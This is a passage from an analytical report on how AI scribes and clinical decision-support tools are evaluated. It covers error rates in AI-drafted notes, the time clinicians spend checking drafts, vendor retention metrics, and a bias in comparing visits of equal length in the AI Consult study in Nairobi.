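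Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which items the models had accepted. A physician co-author agreed with 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an independent clinician agreed with 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected items in their samples to be genuine errors. The models may have rejected many real errors, which would make 31.3% too low. Clinicians may also tend to agree with whatever someone has flagged, which would make their agreement weak evidence that the accepted errors are real.

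### Why published error rates differ so widely

| What the reviewers counted in AI drafts | Notes with at least one | Average per note |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues: any key fact missing or wrong | Not reported | 16.4 |
| Anderson and colleagues: serious errors only | Not reported | 3.0 |
| Fox and colleagues: strict review, all drafts | 31.3% | 1.1 |
| Fox and colleagues: lenient review, sample of 115 drafts | 96.5% | 8.9 |
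| Palm and colleagues: hallucinations only | 31% | Not reported |

The two results of 31% match by coincidence. Palm and colleagues counted only hallucinations, while Fox and colleagues counted all types of error, including omissions, but applied a stricter test.

The same notes can have a low or high error rate depending on whether errors are counted per sentence or per note. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. If each note has 30 sentences and errors occur independently, about 36% of notes would contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.9853³⁰).

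The threshold for calling something an error matters even more. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the possible errors in 115 drafts again, with the same evidence but a more lenient instruction to accept anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor. The share of possible errors it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of drafts with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Neither is the true rate, because the two instructions define an error differently. An evaluator who cares about patient safety will want something close to the original, stricter instruction, while one who wants to know how much editing the drafts need will want the lenient one.

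The reference standard determines which errors reviewers can find. Anderson and colleagues' figures imply about 60 key facts per visit, and a list twice as long would probably reveal more errors in the same drafts. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians judged drafts of their own visits, so they could miss anything they had forgotten. Reviewers also need a rule for facts that appear in the wrong section. Fox and colleagues examined 40 omissions that their models had rejected, ten of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. Some of these would count as errors under a rule that allergies must be in the allergy section.

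Such choices also change the mix of errors. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues verified, but between 54% and 86% in the other studies they compare. Their models accepted 6.1% of possible omissions as errors, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. If the models had accepted both at the same rate, omissions would have been the most common type. Deciding whether a fact belonged in the note takes more judgment than checking a dose, and the strict rule didn't count doubtful cases as errors.

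Reviewers disagree even when they follow the same rule. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 as the sole reviewer would have found errors in 54.8% of the 115 drafts, twice as many as Claude Opus 5. Humans are no more consistent. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, with agreement of 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another study, unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes.

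All the rates in the table are for drafts. Signed notes should contain fewer errors, but the share of errors that remains could vary as much as the draft rates do. Anderson and colleagues mention a review of older dictation software in which between 4.8% and 71% of signed notes contained errors.

### Errors in notes that clinicians write themselves

Clinicians' own notes also omit a lot. Weiner and colleagues describe an earlier study in which actors posing as patients secretly recorded 105 visits to 36 physicians. The physicians' notes left out 455 findings and contained 181 false ones, or 4.3 and 1.7 per visit. Omissions made up about 72% of the errors, close to the 76% that Anderson and colleagues found in AI drafts. The error totals aren't comparable, because the studies used different visits and lists of facts.

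Clinicians leave out some kinds of information more often than others. In the 49 veterans' visits, 92% of notes included the psychological and social issues that the clinician had raised, but only 45% included those that the patient had raised. In one older study covered by the review *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, medical records captured 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of advice to stop smoking.

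Clinicians also document things that didn't happen. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, sent observers with audio recorders to follow nine resident physicians through 180 emergency visits. The physicians thought the study was about how they used their time. The observers confirmed only 53.2% of the body systems that the physicians documented examining. The recordings confirmed 38.5% of the systems documented in the review of systems, a set of questions about symptoms in each part of the body.

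Much of this false content probably came from text that the EHR inserts automatically. In more than half of the visits, the physician used a standard statement that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all 14. Without that statement, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the systems physicians listed individually. The physicians also worked under the old US billing rules, which gave them a financial reason to document more questions and examinations.

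The false entries were mostly in less relevant parts of the examination. Among patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose or throat. A raw count of fabrications would so exaggerate the danger to patients, although a false entry can still lead to an incorrect bill.

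A broad definition of error produces a very high error rate, as it does with AI drafts. *Medical errors in primary care clinics* found documentation errors in 98% of 1,753 records, including inadequate histories, examinations and diagnoses.

These studies show that clinicians' notes are a flawed standard, but not whether AI drafts are better or worse. To compare the two, reviewers have to apply the same rules to both, and Fox and colleagues had no human notes. Palm and colleagues did, and found fewer hallucinations in the human notes than in the AI drafts. However, the physicians who wrote those notes had only heard the recordings, so they couldn't add anything from memory or from an examination.

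A clinician can write that a patient limped even if nobody mentioned it during the visit. A reviewer who has only the audio may count the limp as a fabrication because nothing in the recording supports it. An AI draft that omits the limp will look faultless to the same reviewer. To compare the two notes fairly, an evaluator needs video or an observer in the room, or should at least exclude examination findings that nobody said aloud when scoring both.

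## Checking the draft: the time it takes and the errors it catches

Checking a draft uses up some of the time that the AI saves, and it doesn't catch every error. A clinician who checks quickly keeps more of the saving but signs more mistakes. Two formulas describe the trade-off:

net saving = writing time without AI − (reading + verifying + editing)

errors in the signed note = errors in the draft × share missed in checking + errors introduced by editing

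Checking a draft involves reading it through once, verifying it and editing it. Verifying means comparing the draft with a source such as the recording, the patient's chart or the clinician's memory of the visit. Clinicians can skip this step and still sign a note that looks finished, so it is probably the first one they drop when a clinic runs late.

### Adding up the minutes

Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, estimated the time an AI scribe saved, mostly from word counts. Twenty doctors at a Melbourne hospital used the scribe for 248 patients. Their final notes contained 54,140 words, which would take 17.4 hours to type at 52 words per minute. With the scribe, they estimated that the software took 0.7 hours to write the drafts and the doctors took 3.1 hours to read them and 6.5 hours to edit them. That totals 10.3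 hours, a saving of 7.1 hours, or 1.7 minutes per note.

This estimate includes time to read the draft but not to check whether the patient really said what it reports. It assumes that doctors read at 238 words per minute, a typical speed for adults, so a draft of median length takes 42 seconds to read. Another 1.7 minutes of checking per note would eliminate the saving. The estimate also assumes that doctors would have typed equally long notes without the scribe, which probably overstates the saving.

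Editing took twice as long as reading in this estimate, mainly because the drafts left things out. Doctors made 872 additions, and 722 of them (83%) contained information already in the transcript.

The time it takes to edit a draft differs widely between studies. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, orthopedic surgeons' notes took 55.1 seconds to edit and 81.2 seconds to write from scratch. But *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The UCLA physicians in the trial by Lukac and colleagues took about that long to write a whole note without a scribe.

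If a draft is poorly checked, the clinician who receives it may also have to spend time looking for reasons it leaves out. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes an online post by a clinician in a rehabilitation unit who had received an AI-generated discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the patient's new drugs, but it didn't explain the dose of an anticonvulsant or mention whether the patient had had a seizure.

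### Serious errors at UC Davis

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician scored 4 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, meaning a risk of serious or imminent harm if left uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which was not the plan. Another left out a CT scan that the clinician had discussed.

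Physicians reported serious errors in 19 of 356 drafts, or 5.3% (95% confidence interval about 3.4% to 8.2%). The true rate could be higher, because they rated drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and did not compare them systematically with transcripts. If they noticed half of the drafts with serious errors, the true rate would be over 10%. It could also be lower, because each physician decided what counted as serious, and a stricter definition might have included fewer than 19 drafts.

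Omissions were the most common problem, occurring in 18% of the drafts. But of the 23 serious errors in the 19 drafts, nine were fabrications and only seven were omissions. Serious omissions may be undercounted because they are harder to notice.

### Why few edits can mean a good draft or a poor check

The scribe's vendor also measured how much the Davis physicians edited, although it could supply data on individual notes for only 960 of them. Physicians left 14.9% of these notes unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

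These percentages don't show who checked carefully. Suppose a 200-word draft contains one wrong dose. One physician compares every line with the visit and corrects the dose, which changes 0.5% of the words. A second signs without reading and changes nothing. A third rewrites 40% of the draft in her own style but misses the dose. The third would look the most careful if we judged by the amount of editing.

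Ear, nose and throat specialists at Davis reported no errors in any of the 26 drafts they rated. Yet physicians changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes from that specialty that had editing data, evidently for reasons other than correcting errors.

Looking at what clinicians change is more informative. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at another Californian health system. Of these passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures and orders, 30.3% symptoms and 27.3% medication, but only 7.2% involved language style. One clinician replaced "one pump" of the epilepsy drug Keppra with 500 mg. Some factual edits make a correct statement more precise, such as changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy". Comparing drafts with signed notes also can't find errors that clinicians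 left uncorrected.

*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed a group that included 141 British general practitioners who use AI scribes. Of these, 41% said they correct nearly all of the generated documentation, and 16% said they correct a tenth of it or less. Some of the 16% may correct little because their drafts are excellent, while others may not be checking them.

### A vendor's measure of effort saved

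The scribe vendor Knowtex uses the share of text that clinicians keep as its main measure of success. Kang and Zhang (2026), in *KnowBench*, call it "effort reduction":

effort reduction = draft text kept in the signed note ÷ all text in the draft

The reported figure is 97.99% across more than a million signed visits in 13 specialties, or at least 95.7% if formatting changes also count as edits.

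The measure doesn't count anything the clinician adds. In Melbourne, doctors deleted 2,274 of the 44,589 words in the drafts, so the scribe they used would score about 95%. But the doctors also typed 18,140 new words, and editing took more than a third as long as typing every note from scratch. A vendor could also raise its score by drafting only the parts of a note that clinicians rarely change.

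Kang and Zhang anticipate this problem. They set rules that require vendors to publish how much of the final note the AI wrote, what share of drafts clinicians signed, and how the score varies between visits, but they withhold all three figures for Knowtex. They also acknowledge that some of the retained text may be standard wording or material carried forward from earlier visits, which clinicians don't always read.

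A clinician who signs every draft unread produces a perfect retention score. Kang and Zhang state that an accepted note isn't necessarily correct, and they propose looking for notes with high retention and almost no review time. That check is useful, but they publish no review times. Knowtex also trains its models on clinicians' corrections, but that training can't fix a type of error that clinicians routinely overlook.

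### What a careful check costs

Suppose a clinician signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day for 220 days a year, or 4,400 notes. The 5.3% rate of serious errors comes from Davis, and the other inputs are assumptions. A quick check catches 30% of the serious errors, while a careful check catches 80% but takes 1.5 minutes more per note. Each faulty draft contains one serious error, and editing introduces no new ones.

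| Per year | Quick check | Careful check |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 233 | 233 |
| Serious errors caught | 70 | 187 |
| Serious errors left in signed notes | 163 | 47 |
| Extra checking time | 0 | 110 hours |

The careful check catches about 117 more serious errors for 110 hours of work, or about 57 minutes per additional error caught. That time would be 88 minutes if 3.4% of drafts have a serious error and 37 minutes if 8.2% do, the two ends of the confidence interval for the Davis rate. As drafts improve, each error therefore takes longer to catch, and it becomes more tempting to stop checking.

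Spending an hour to prevent a dangerous prescription seems reasonable, but not every error that a physician rates as serious would harm someone, because a colleague, a pharmacist or the patient may notice it first.

The 110 hours may also exceed the time the scribe saves. Most studies in working clinics found savings of half a minute to two minutes per visit, after counting whatever checking the clinicians did. If that checking was quick, spending another 1.5 minutes on each note would turn a one-minute saving into a half-minute loss.

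Errors that clinicians introduce while editing could change the totals a little. One serious error in every 400 notes would add 11 a year. But the result depends most on the shares of draft errors that clinicians catch, and there is little evidence on these shares in practice.

### How often reviewers miss errors

Reviewers can miss about half of the omissions in an AI summary even when they are looking for them. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to mark important information missing from AI summaries of medical conversations and hospital records. Without help, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review. A doctor signing notes between patients has much less time and isn't concentrating on omissions, so she would probably find fewer.

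The 50.4% figure may slightly understate how well the clinicians did. An AI model selected the facts that the summaries should have included, and when two clinicians labeled a sample of the documents, they agreed only partly with the model and with each other. Some of the omissions counted as missed may have been facts that a clinician saw and considered unimportant.

Reviewers are better at catching some other kinds of error. *For the record* cites evidence that human review of notes produced by speech recognition reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often makes a sentence look odd, which helps the reviewer notice it.

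Experiments with planted errors show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
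|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These percentages don't apply directly to clinical notes, because rating a mammogram requires judgment, whereas a clinician can often remember which drug she prescribed. But the experiment resembles the use of a scribe in that a clinician who has signed many good drafts in a row also has reason to trust the next one.

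Resident physicians, who are still in training, saved the most time with AI scribes in the JAMA cohort, so it matters whether experience affects how well clinicians check the drafts. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that no study has measured whether trainees catch errors in AI-drafted notes. It proposes planting errors in notes from simulated visits and asking trainees how confident they are before showing them what they missed.

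It is also unclear whether clinicians catch more errors when they spend longer on a draft. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. This happened about equally often with and without time pressure, although the pathologists' errors were larger under pressure. The 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right, so 7% is not the share of wrong advice that the pathologists accepted.

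None of these experiments shows that spending more time checking a draft leads clinicians to catch more errors. A clinician can spend three minutes improving the wording without comparing the allergy list with what the patient said. In the example above, the careful check takes 1.5 minutes longer and raises the share of errors caught by 50 percentage points. An evaluator would have to test whether real clinicians achieve a similar gain.

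### When a good draft saves no time

Even a good draft saves little time if the clinician verifies all of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on how well patients were following their treatment. They changed only about 8.3% of the content and found no dangerous errors. They rated the drafts 4.86 on a ten-point scale where 5 stood for their usual handwritten reports, which typically took 15 minutes or more. Their average rating for time saved was 4.79, so they felt the drafts had saved them no time.

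Zhang and colleagues call this an "accountability paradox". Physicians remain responsible for every statement, so they check them all, however good the draft is. This is plausible, but the study measured physicians' impressions rather than the minutes they spent, and one physician rated the time saving at 5.38 while another rated it at 4.00. Physicians may also check less after using the tool for a few months, which would save time but let more errors through.

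Physicians can also overestimate how much time AI saves them. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, 87.5% of physicians said that AI summaries of patients' records would make them faster, but the summaries didn't significantly reduce the time physicians needed to answer questions about the records.

*Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports a small trial at Kyoto University Hospital that measured both time and quality. The trial randomly assigned eye doctors to edit AI drafts or to write from scratch with similar templates. In early 2025, seventeen doctors each wrote a discharge summary and a referral letter for six simulated patients. Specialists who didn't know which method a doctor had used rated the documents from 0 to 10, and also rated the unedited AI drafts.

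| | Discharge summary | Referral letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time with an AI draft, compared with writing from scratch (95% CI) | −59 s (−151 to +32) | +53 s (−7 to +113) |
| Quality: edited AI draft | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Quality: written from scratch | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| Quality: unedited AI draft | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Editing greatly improved the AI drafts. The edited versions scored higher than the documents doctors wrote alone, but the difference was statistically significant only for referral letters. There was no clear effect on time. Taken at face value, the two estimates almost cancel out, and doctors saved about six seconds per patient.

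Takayama and colleagues suggest that referral letters took longer with AI because they vary more than summaries and doctors had to adapt the rigid template. Another possible explanation is that there was less time to save on a letter. Writing from scratch took roughly seven and a half minutes for a summary and less than three minutes for a letter. Doctors always wrote the letter second, so they already knew the case and could write it quickly. AI could likewise have little time to save on a short clinic note about a sore throat.

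The trial did not measure the share of errors that doctors missed, because the raters scored quality and did not count the errors that remained. Only one specialist rated each case. The software also extracted facts from written records, which the doctors could search. A doctor checking a note about a conversation usually has to rely on memory, so might catch fewer errors.

### Draft replies to patients

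Health systems also use AI to draft replies to patients' online messages, and clinicians must likewise choose between a quick check and a careful one. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems* describes a 2024 study in which 7% of the drafts would have been unsafe if left unedited.

Clinicians discard most draft replies, and the time they spend reading those drafts is lost. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never answered. If each draft takes 10 seconds to read, and a clinician uses one in five and saves 40 seconds of writing with it, she spends 50 seconds reading for every 40 she saves. *A systematic review of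 early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes one study in real use in which reading time rose and reply time did not change.

In a larger study, Dartmouth researchers used 146,000 real conversations to compare AI-drafted replies with what physicians would write. The drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions and contained irrelevant or inaccurate details, according to Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*. The headline conclusion, that drafts often create more editing work than they save, is based on how closely the texts matched, not on timing physicians at work.

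Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the same researchers found that adapting the AI to each physician's way of writing reduced editing by 26%. Personalized drafts should also save editing time in clinical notes. But they don't make verifying them any faster, and a clinician may be less suspicious of a mistake written in her own style.

### Can software make checking faster without missing more?

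Some tools link each sentence of a draft to the part of the recording or record that supports it, so a clinician who doubts a dose can go straight to where it was mentioned. In a small design workshop for *EndoExtract* (2026), a tool that extracts findings from ultrasound reports, highlighted evidence made text easier to check, but numbers still took effort because users had to work out what each one referred to in the report. *EndoExtract* also warns that highlighting can create a false sense of security and encourage people to skim.

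A more basic limitation of links is that they start from sentences in the draft, so they can expose a fabrication or a wrong dose but not an omitted allergy. To find omissions, the software has to start from the conversation and look for what is missing from the note.

The CARE system checks a draft for both unsupported statements and omissions. One AI model rates how well the source supports each draft sentence, how important each source sentence is, and whether the draft covers it. The developers then use documents with known errors to choose how doubtful a sentence must be before the system flags it. They can, for example, set the system to miss no more than 15% of omissions on average. It can still miss more than that in an individual document, and the average may exceed 15% if a hospital's documents differ from the ones used to set the threshold.

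In drafts based on medical conversations, CARE caught 87.5% of the fabrications by flagging about 14% of the sentences. To catch 88.7% of the omissions, it had to flag 15 of the 52 sentences in an average transcript. Judging by the average error rates, only about five of those 15 were real omissions, and the rest were false alarms. With long hospital records, it had to flag more than 60% of the source text, so a reviewer would still have to check most of it.

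Bedi and colleagues tested the flags with the same three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper. The clinicians marked 60.3% of the omissions with the flags and 50.4% without them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The share with flags rises to 79.0% if it includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinicians ignored. Reviews took 11.3 minutes with the flags and 11.4 minutes without them.

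The flags did not clearly improve the edited summaries. An automated check showed that clinicians reduced omissions by similar amounts with and without flags. They also edited fabricated sentences about equally often whether or not the software had flagged them. A flag helps only if the clinician acts on it, and clinicians who see many false alarms may learn to ignore flags.

Reducing false alarms is as important as catching more errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automatic checker for draft replies that also receives relevant local information. The checker caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms with this information than without it. Omissions remained hard to catch because finding them often requires a checklist of things that neither the patient's message nor the draft mentions.

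AI models that review clinical notes also find more omissions with a checklist. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the companion study to the audit by Fox and colleagues, most of the improvement came from having the model check the note for each fact separately and then acting on those answers. Giving the model a list of facts and asking for an overall score helped much less. Even the better method failed when the note omitted a fact in one place but included it elsewhere.

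Clinicians can use a short checklist without any new software. Fox and colleagues found that errors were concentrated in allergies, medication, invented patient identities and, for telephone calls, invented examinations. A clinician with 30 seconds to verify a draft should start with the patient's name, the allergies and each drug and dose, and then look for any examination she didn't perform. Before reading the draft, she can also recall the two or three most important things the patient said, then check that the draft includes them.

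## Comparing errors between visits of the same length

A tool that makes visits longer may reduce errors only because clinicians have more time to think. To separate the tool's effect from the effect of time, an evaluator might compare visits of the same length with and without the tool. But because the tool itself changes how long visits take, this comparison can make it seem to prevent or cause errors when it doesn't. The 2025 study of the checking tool AI Consult includes a comparison of this kind.

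### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a chain of clinics in Nairobi where most patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a one-year internship. AI Consult comments on the clinical officer's own note each time she moves on from one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medication). GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, processes the record so far and returns a color with an explanation. Green means no concerns, yellow is a notification she can open or ignore, and red is a warning she has to acknowledge before continuing.

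In one case, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old. The child's blood test showed anemia, which the diagnosis didn't mention. AI Consult displayed a red warning, and the clinician added iron deficiency anemia to the record.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes a study in which Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, from January 30 to April 18, 2025. For the other clinicians, the tool stored its comments without showing them. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

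A panel of 108 physicians who knew nothing about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. They gave each record 1 to 5 points in four categories, and the researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as an error. After a first month in which clinicians got used to the tool, those who had it made fewer errors in every category:

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% CI) |
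|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The error rates are approximate, worked out from the published reductions and the paper's estimates of how many errors the tool would prevent in a year.

Clinicians with AI Consult also took longer, with a median attending time of 16.43 minutes compared with 13.01 for clinicians without it. By the end of the study, their median note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490.

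### Two ways of dividing the visits

To see how time and errors were connected, the researchers grouped visits of up to 30 minutes into five-minute bins by attending time and compared the quality of treatment within each bin. Treatment was better in visits with AI Consult than in visits of similar length without it. They conclude that the tool reduces errors "even when controlling for visit duration".

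The researchers also grouped visits by the number of times the software ran, which they call triggers, counting green, yellow and red results. When there were few triggers, visits with and without AI Consult took about the same time and had similar rates of treatment errors. As triggers increased, visits with AI Consult grew longer relative to those without it, but their error rate rose more slowly. They infer that clinicians spent the extra time acting on the comments and made fewer errors as a result.

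GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, graded the treatment in both comparisons, which gave the researchers many more rated visits than the physicians could provide. Its ratings of treatment errors matched physicians' ratings slightly better than the physicians' ratings matched each other. But its ratings showed a larger benefit across the whole study, a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors compared with 12.7% in the physicians' ratings. One possible reason, which the researchers acknowledge, is that clinicians whose notes are checked by one AI model may learn to write notes that another AI model rates highly. The reduction based on GPT-4.1's ratings also fell to 12.8% in one of two analyses that adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics. The breakdowns by time and by triggers are unadjusted.

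The comparison by visit length shows the average treatment rating on the five-point scale, although the text describes it as showing error rates. The average can improve without any fall in the number of errors, because appropriate treatment scores 4 if the record contains no advice to the patient or follow-up plan, and 5 if it does. The physicians judged that such advice was missing from 55.4% of records with AI Consult and 62.6% without it. That difference alone could raise the average rating.

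The paper's main text and results appendix don't define attending time either, so a reader can't tell whether a visit's bin depends on work done after the patient leaves.

### Why visits of the same length can be different

Comparing visits of equal length would be misleading even with perfect grading and a clear definition of time. Suppose half of a clinic's visits are simple and half are complex. Without a tool, simple visits take 10 minutes and 10% of their notes have errors, while complex visits take 15 minutes and 40% of their notes have errors. The clinic tries a slow tool that adds five minutes to every visit and a fast tool that saves five minutes. Neither tool prevents or causes any errors.

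| Length of visit | Errors without a tool | Errors with the slow tool | Errors with the fast tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | no visits | no visits | 10% |
| 10 minutes | 10% | no visits | 40% |
| 15 minutes | 40% | 10% | no visits |
| 20 minutes | no visits | 40% | no visits |
| All visits | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Neither tool affects errors, but only the bottom row shows this. Among 15-minute visits, the error rate is 10% with the slow tool and 40% without it, because the visits with the tool are simple ones that it has prolonged and those without it are complex. Among 10-minute visits, the error rate is 40% with the fast tool and 10% without it, because the tool has shortened complex visits to the length of simple ones.

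The comparison can also hide an increase in errors. If the slow tool raised the error rate to 20% in simple visits and 50% in complex ones, the 15-minute bin would show 20% with the tool and 40% without it. The tool would seem to halve the error rate, when it actually caused 10 more errors in every 100 visits.

If a tool adds the same time to every visit and errors increase steadily with visit length, the size of the false benefit is easy to calculate:

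false reduction in errors = minutes the tool adds × increase in the error rate per extra minute

In the example, errors increase by 6 percentage points per minute of visit length, so five added minutes produce a false reduction of 30 points. Penda's clinicians took about 3.4 minutes longer with AI Consult. Assuming their treatment errors without the tool increased by 2 points per minute, the false reduction would be about 7 points, as large as the whole difference between the two groups in the physicians' ratings. If longer visits had fewer errors, because careful clinicians take their time, the comparison would instead make the tool look worse than it is.

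Five-minute bins don't avoid this problem, and narrower ones wouldn't either. If AI Consult had added 3.4 minutes to every visit, about two-thirds of visits would have moved up a bin. With one-minute bins, all of them would have moved. The 30-minute limit causes another problem, because a 28-minute visit that the tool lengthens to 32 minutes drops out of the comparison, while a similar visit without the tool stays in. Matching visits by length or controlling for length in a regression introduces the same bias.

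An AI tool can change both the length of a visit and its outcome. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. AI Consult displayed a yellow comment about his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart and heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the comment, the visit would have been shorter and the diagnosis missed. The comment probably moved the visit into a longer bin, where an evaluator would compare it with visits that took that long without any prompting, so the comparison can't correctly measure the tool's benefit to the boy.

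### Trigger counts have the same problem

The tool can also change the number of triggers, because the software runs again when a clinician reads a comment and changes a diagnosis or prescription. Suppose two clinicians each prescribe an unnecessary antibiotic in an otherwise simple visit with five triggers. The clinician with AI Consult sees a red warning and removes the drug, so her visit ends with six triggers and no error. The other clinician gets no warning and leaves the prescription in place, so his visit ends with five triggers and an error.

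An evaluator would then compare her visit with other six-trigger visits without the tool. In those visits, clinicians went back to a part of the record on their own, perhaps because the case was difficult. Visits with AI Consult had an average of about 7.5 responses, more than one for each of the record's five parts, so many clinicians evidently went back and changed some of them.

The researchers' explanation is still plausible, because clinicians need time to act on comments and the comments were often useful. But the same pattern could appear if clinicians merely reworded their notes until the warnings went away.

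Comparing only visits with red results can introduce a different bias. In visits with at least one red result for diagnosis, AI Consult was associated with 31.5% fewer diagnostic errors, about twice the reduction across all visits. However, clinicians with the tool learned to avoid red results. At the start of the study, the first check of at least one part of the record was red in 45% of their visits, and this share fell to 35% by the end. It stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians without the tool. If clinicians with the tool learned to avoid the easiest mistakes first, their remaining visits with red results would be harder than the other group's, and the comparison would understate the tool's benefit.

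### What the whole groups show

Comparing all visits by clinicians assigned to AI Consult with all visits by the other clinicians avoids these problems, because a visit stays in its group however long it takes. Clinicians were assigned the tool at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start. The physicians' ratings are therefore evidence that clinicians in the AI group wrote records with fewer errors, and the logs are evidence that their attending times were longer.

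Randomly assigning 106 clinicians balances the two groups less well than randomly assigning 39,579 patients would. One of Penda's three regions accounted for 42.8% of the AI group's visits and 34.2% of the other group's. Adjusting for the clinic, the clinician and some patient characteristics barely changed the physicians' results for diagnosis and treatment, but it reduced the benefit for history and examination from 32% to 25%.

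The whole-group comparison also includes the effect of Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use the software well. After the first month, Penda coached the AI group, praised clinicians who used the tool well and showed each of them how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their colleagues. During that first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with AI Consult, with an interval from 3.0% higher to 11.1% lower. A clinic that installs the software without the coaching may see a smaller benefit.

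Comparing the groups also doesn't show whether the extra minutes were necessary. Clinicians without AI Consult might also have made fewer errors with 3.4 more minutes per patient. Or much of the added time may be note-writing that clinicians moved into the visit because of Penda's coaching. Telling these possibilities apart would require a different kind of comparison.

### Fairer ways to compare

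To compare similar visits, an evaluator should group them by something the tool can't change, such as what the clinic knows before the clinician starts. This usually includes the patient's age, existing illnesses and reason for coming, and may include a temperature and heart rate measured by a nurse. In the worked example, grouping by complexity gives the right answer for both tools. With or without either tool, the error rate is 10% for simple visits and 40% for complex ones, and the five-minute change in visit length appears separately.

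The Nairobi researchers similarly grouped visits by how urgent or serious the rating physicians judged them to be. Treatment errors were 17.0% lower with AI Consult in the least serious cases, 9.8% lower in the middle group and 10.4% lower in the most serious. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so there is no clear trend. Grouping by seriousness is better than grouping by time because the tool doesn't change how ill a patient is on arrival. However, the physicians judged seriousness from the finished record, and AI Consult affects what clinicians write there. Using a nurse's assessment on arrival would avoid that problem.

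If visit length itself is of interest, the evaluator can use visits from before the tool was introduced to predict how long a visit should take, given the patient's age and complaint. She then groups the new visits by predicted length instead of actual length, so a visit predicted to take 15 minutes stays in the 15-minute group even if using the tool makes it last 20. The prediction will often be wrong for an individual visit, but it is wrong in the same way for visits with and without the tool.

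Reporting visit time and errors together is simpler and needs no bins. In Nairobi, AI Consult was associated with 3.4 more minutes per visit and about 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. That is about 48 added minutes per treatment error avoided, or between 33 and 88 minutes across the confidence interval for treatment errors. Counting all four types of error, it is about 14 minutes per error. These figures are rough because the added time is a difference between medians, not an average, and the errors vary in importance. But a clinic manager can use them to decide whether the tool is worth the added time, which she can't do with an error rate for 15-minute visits.

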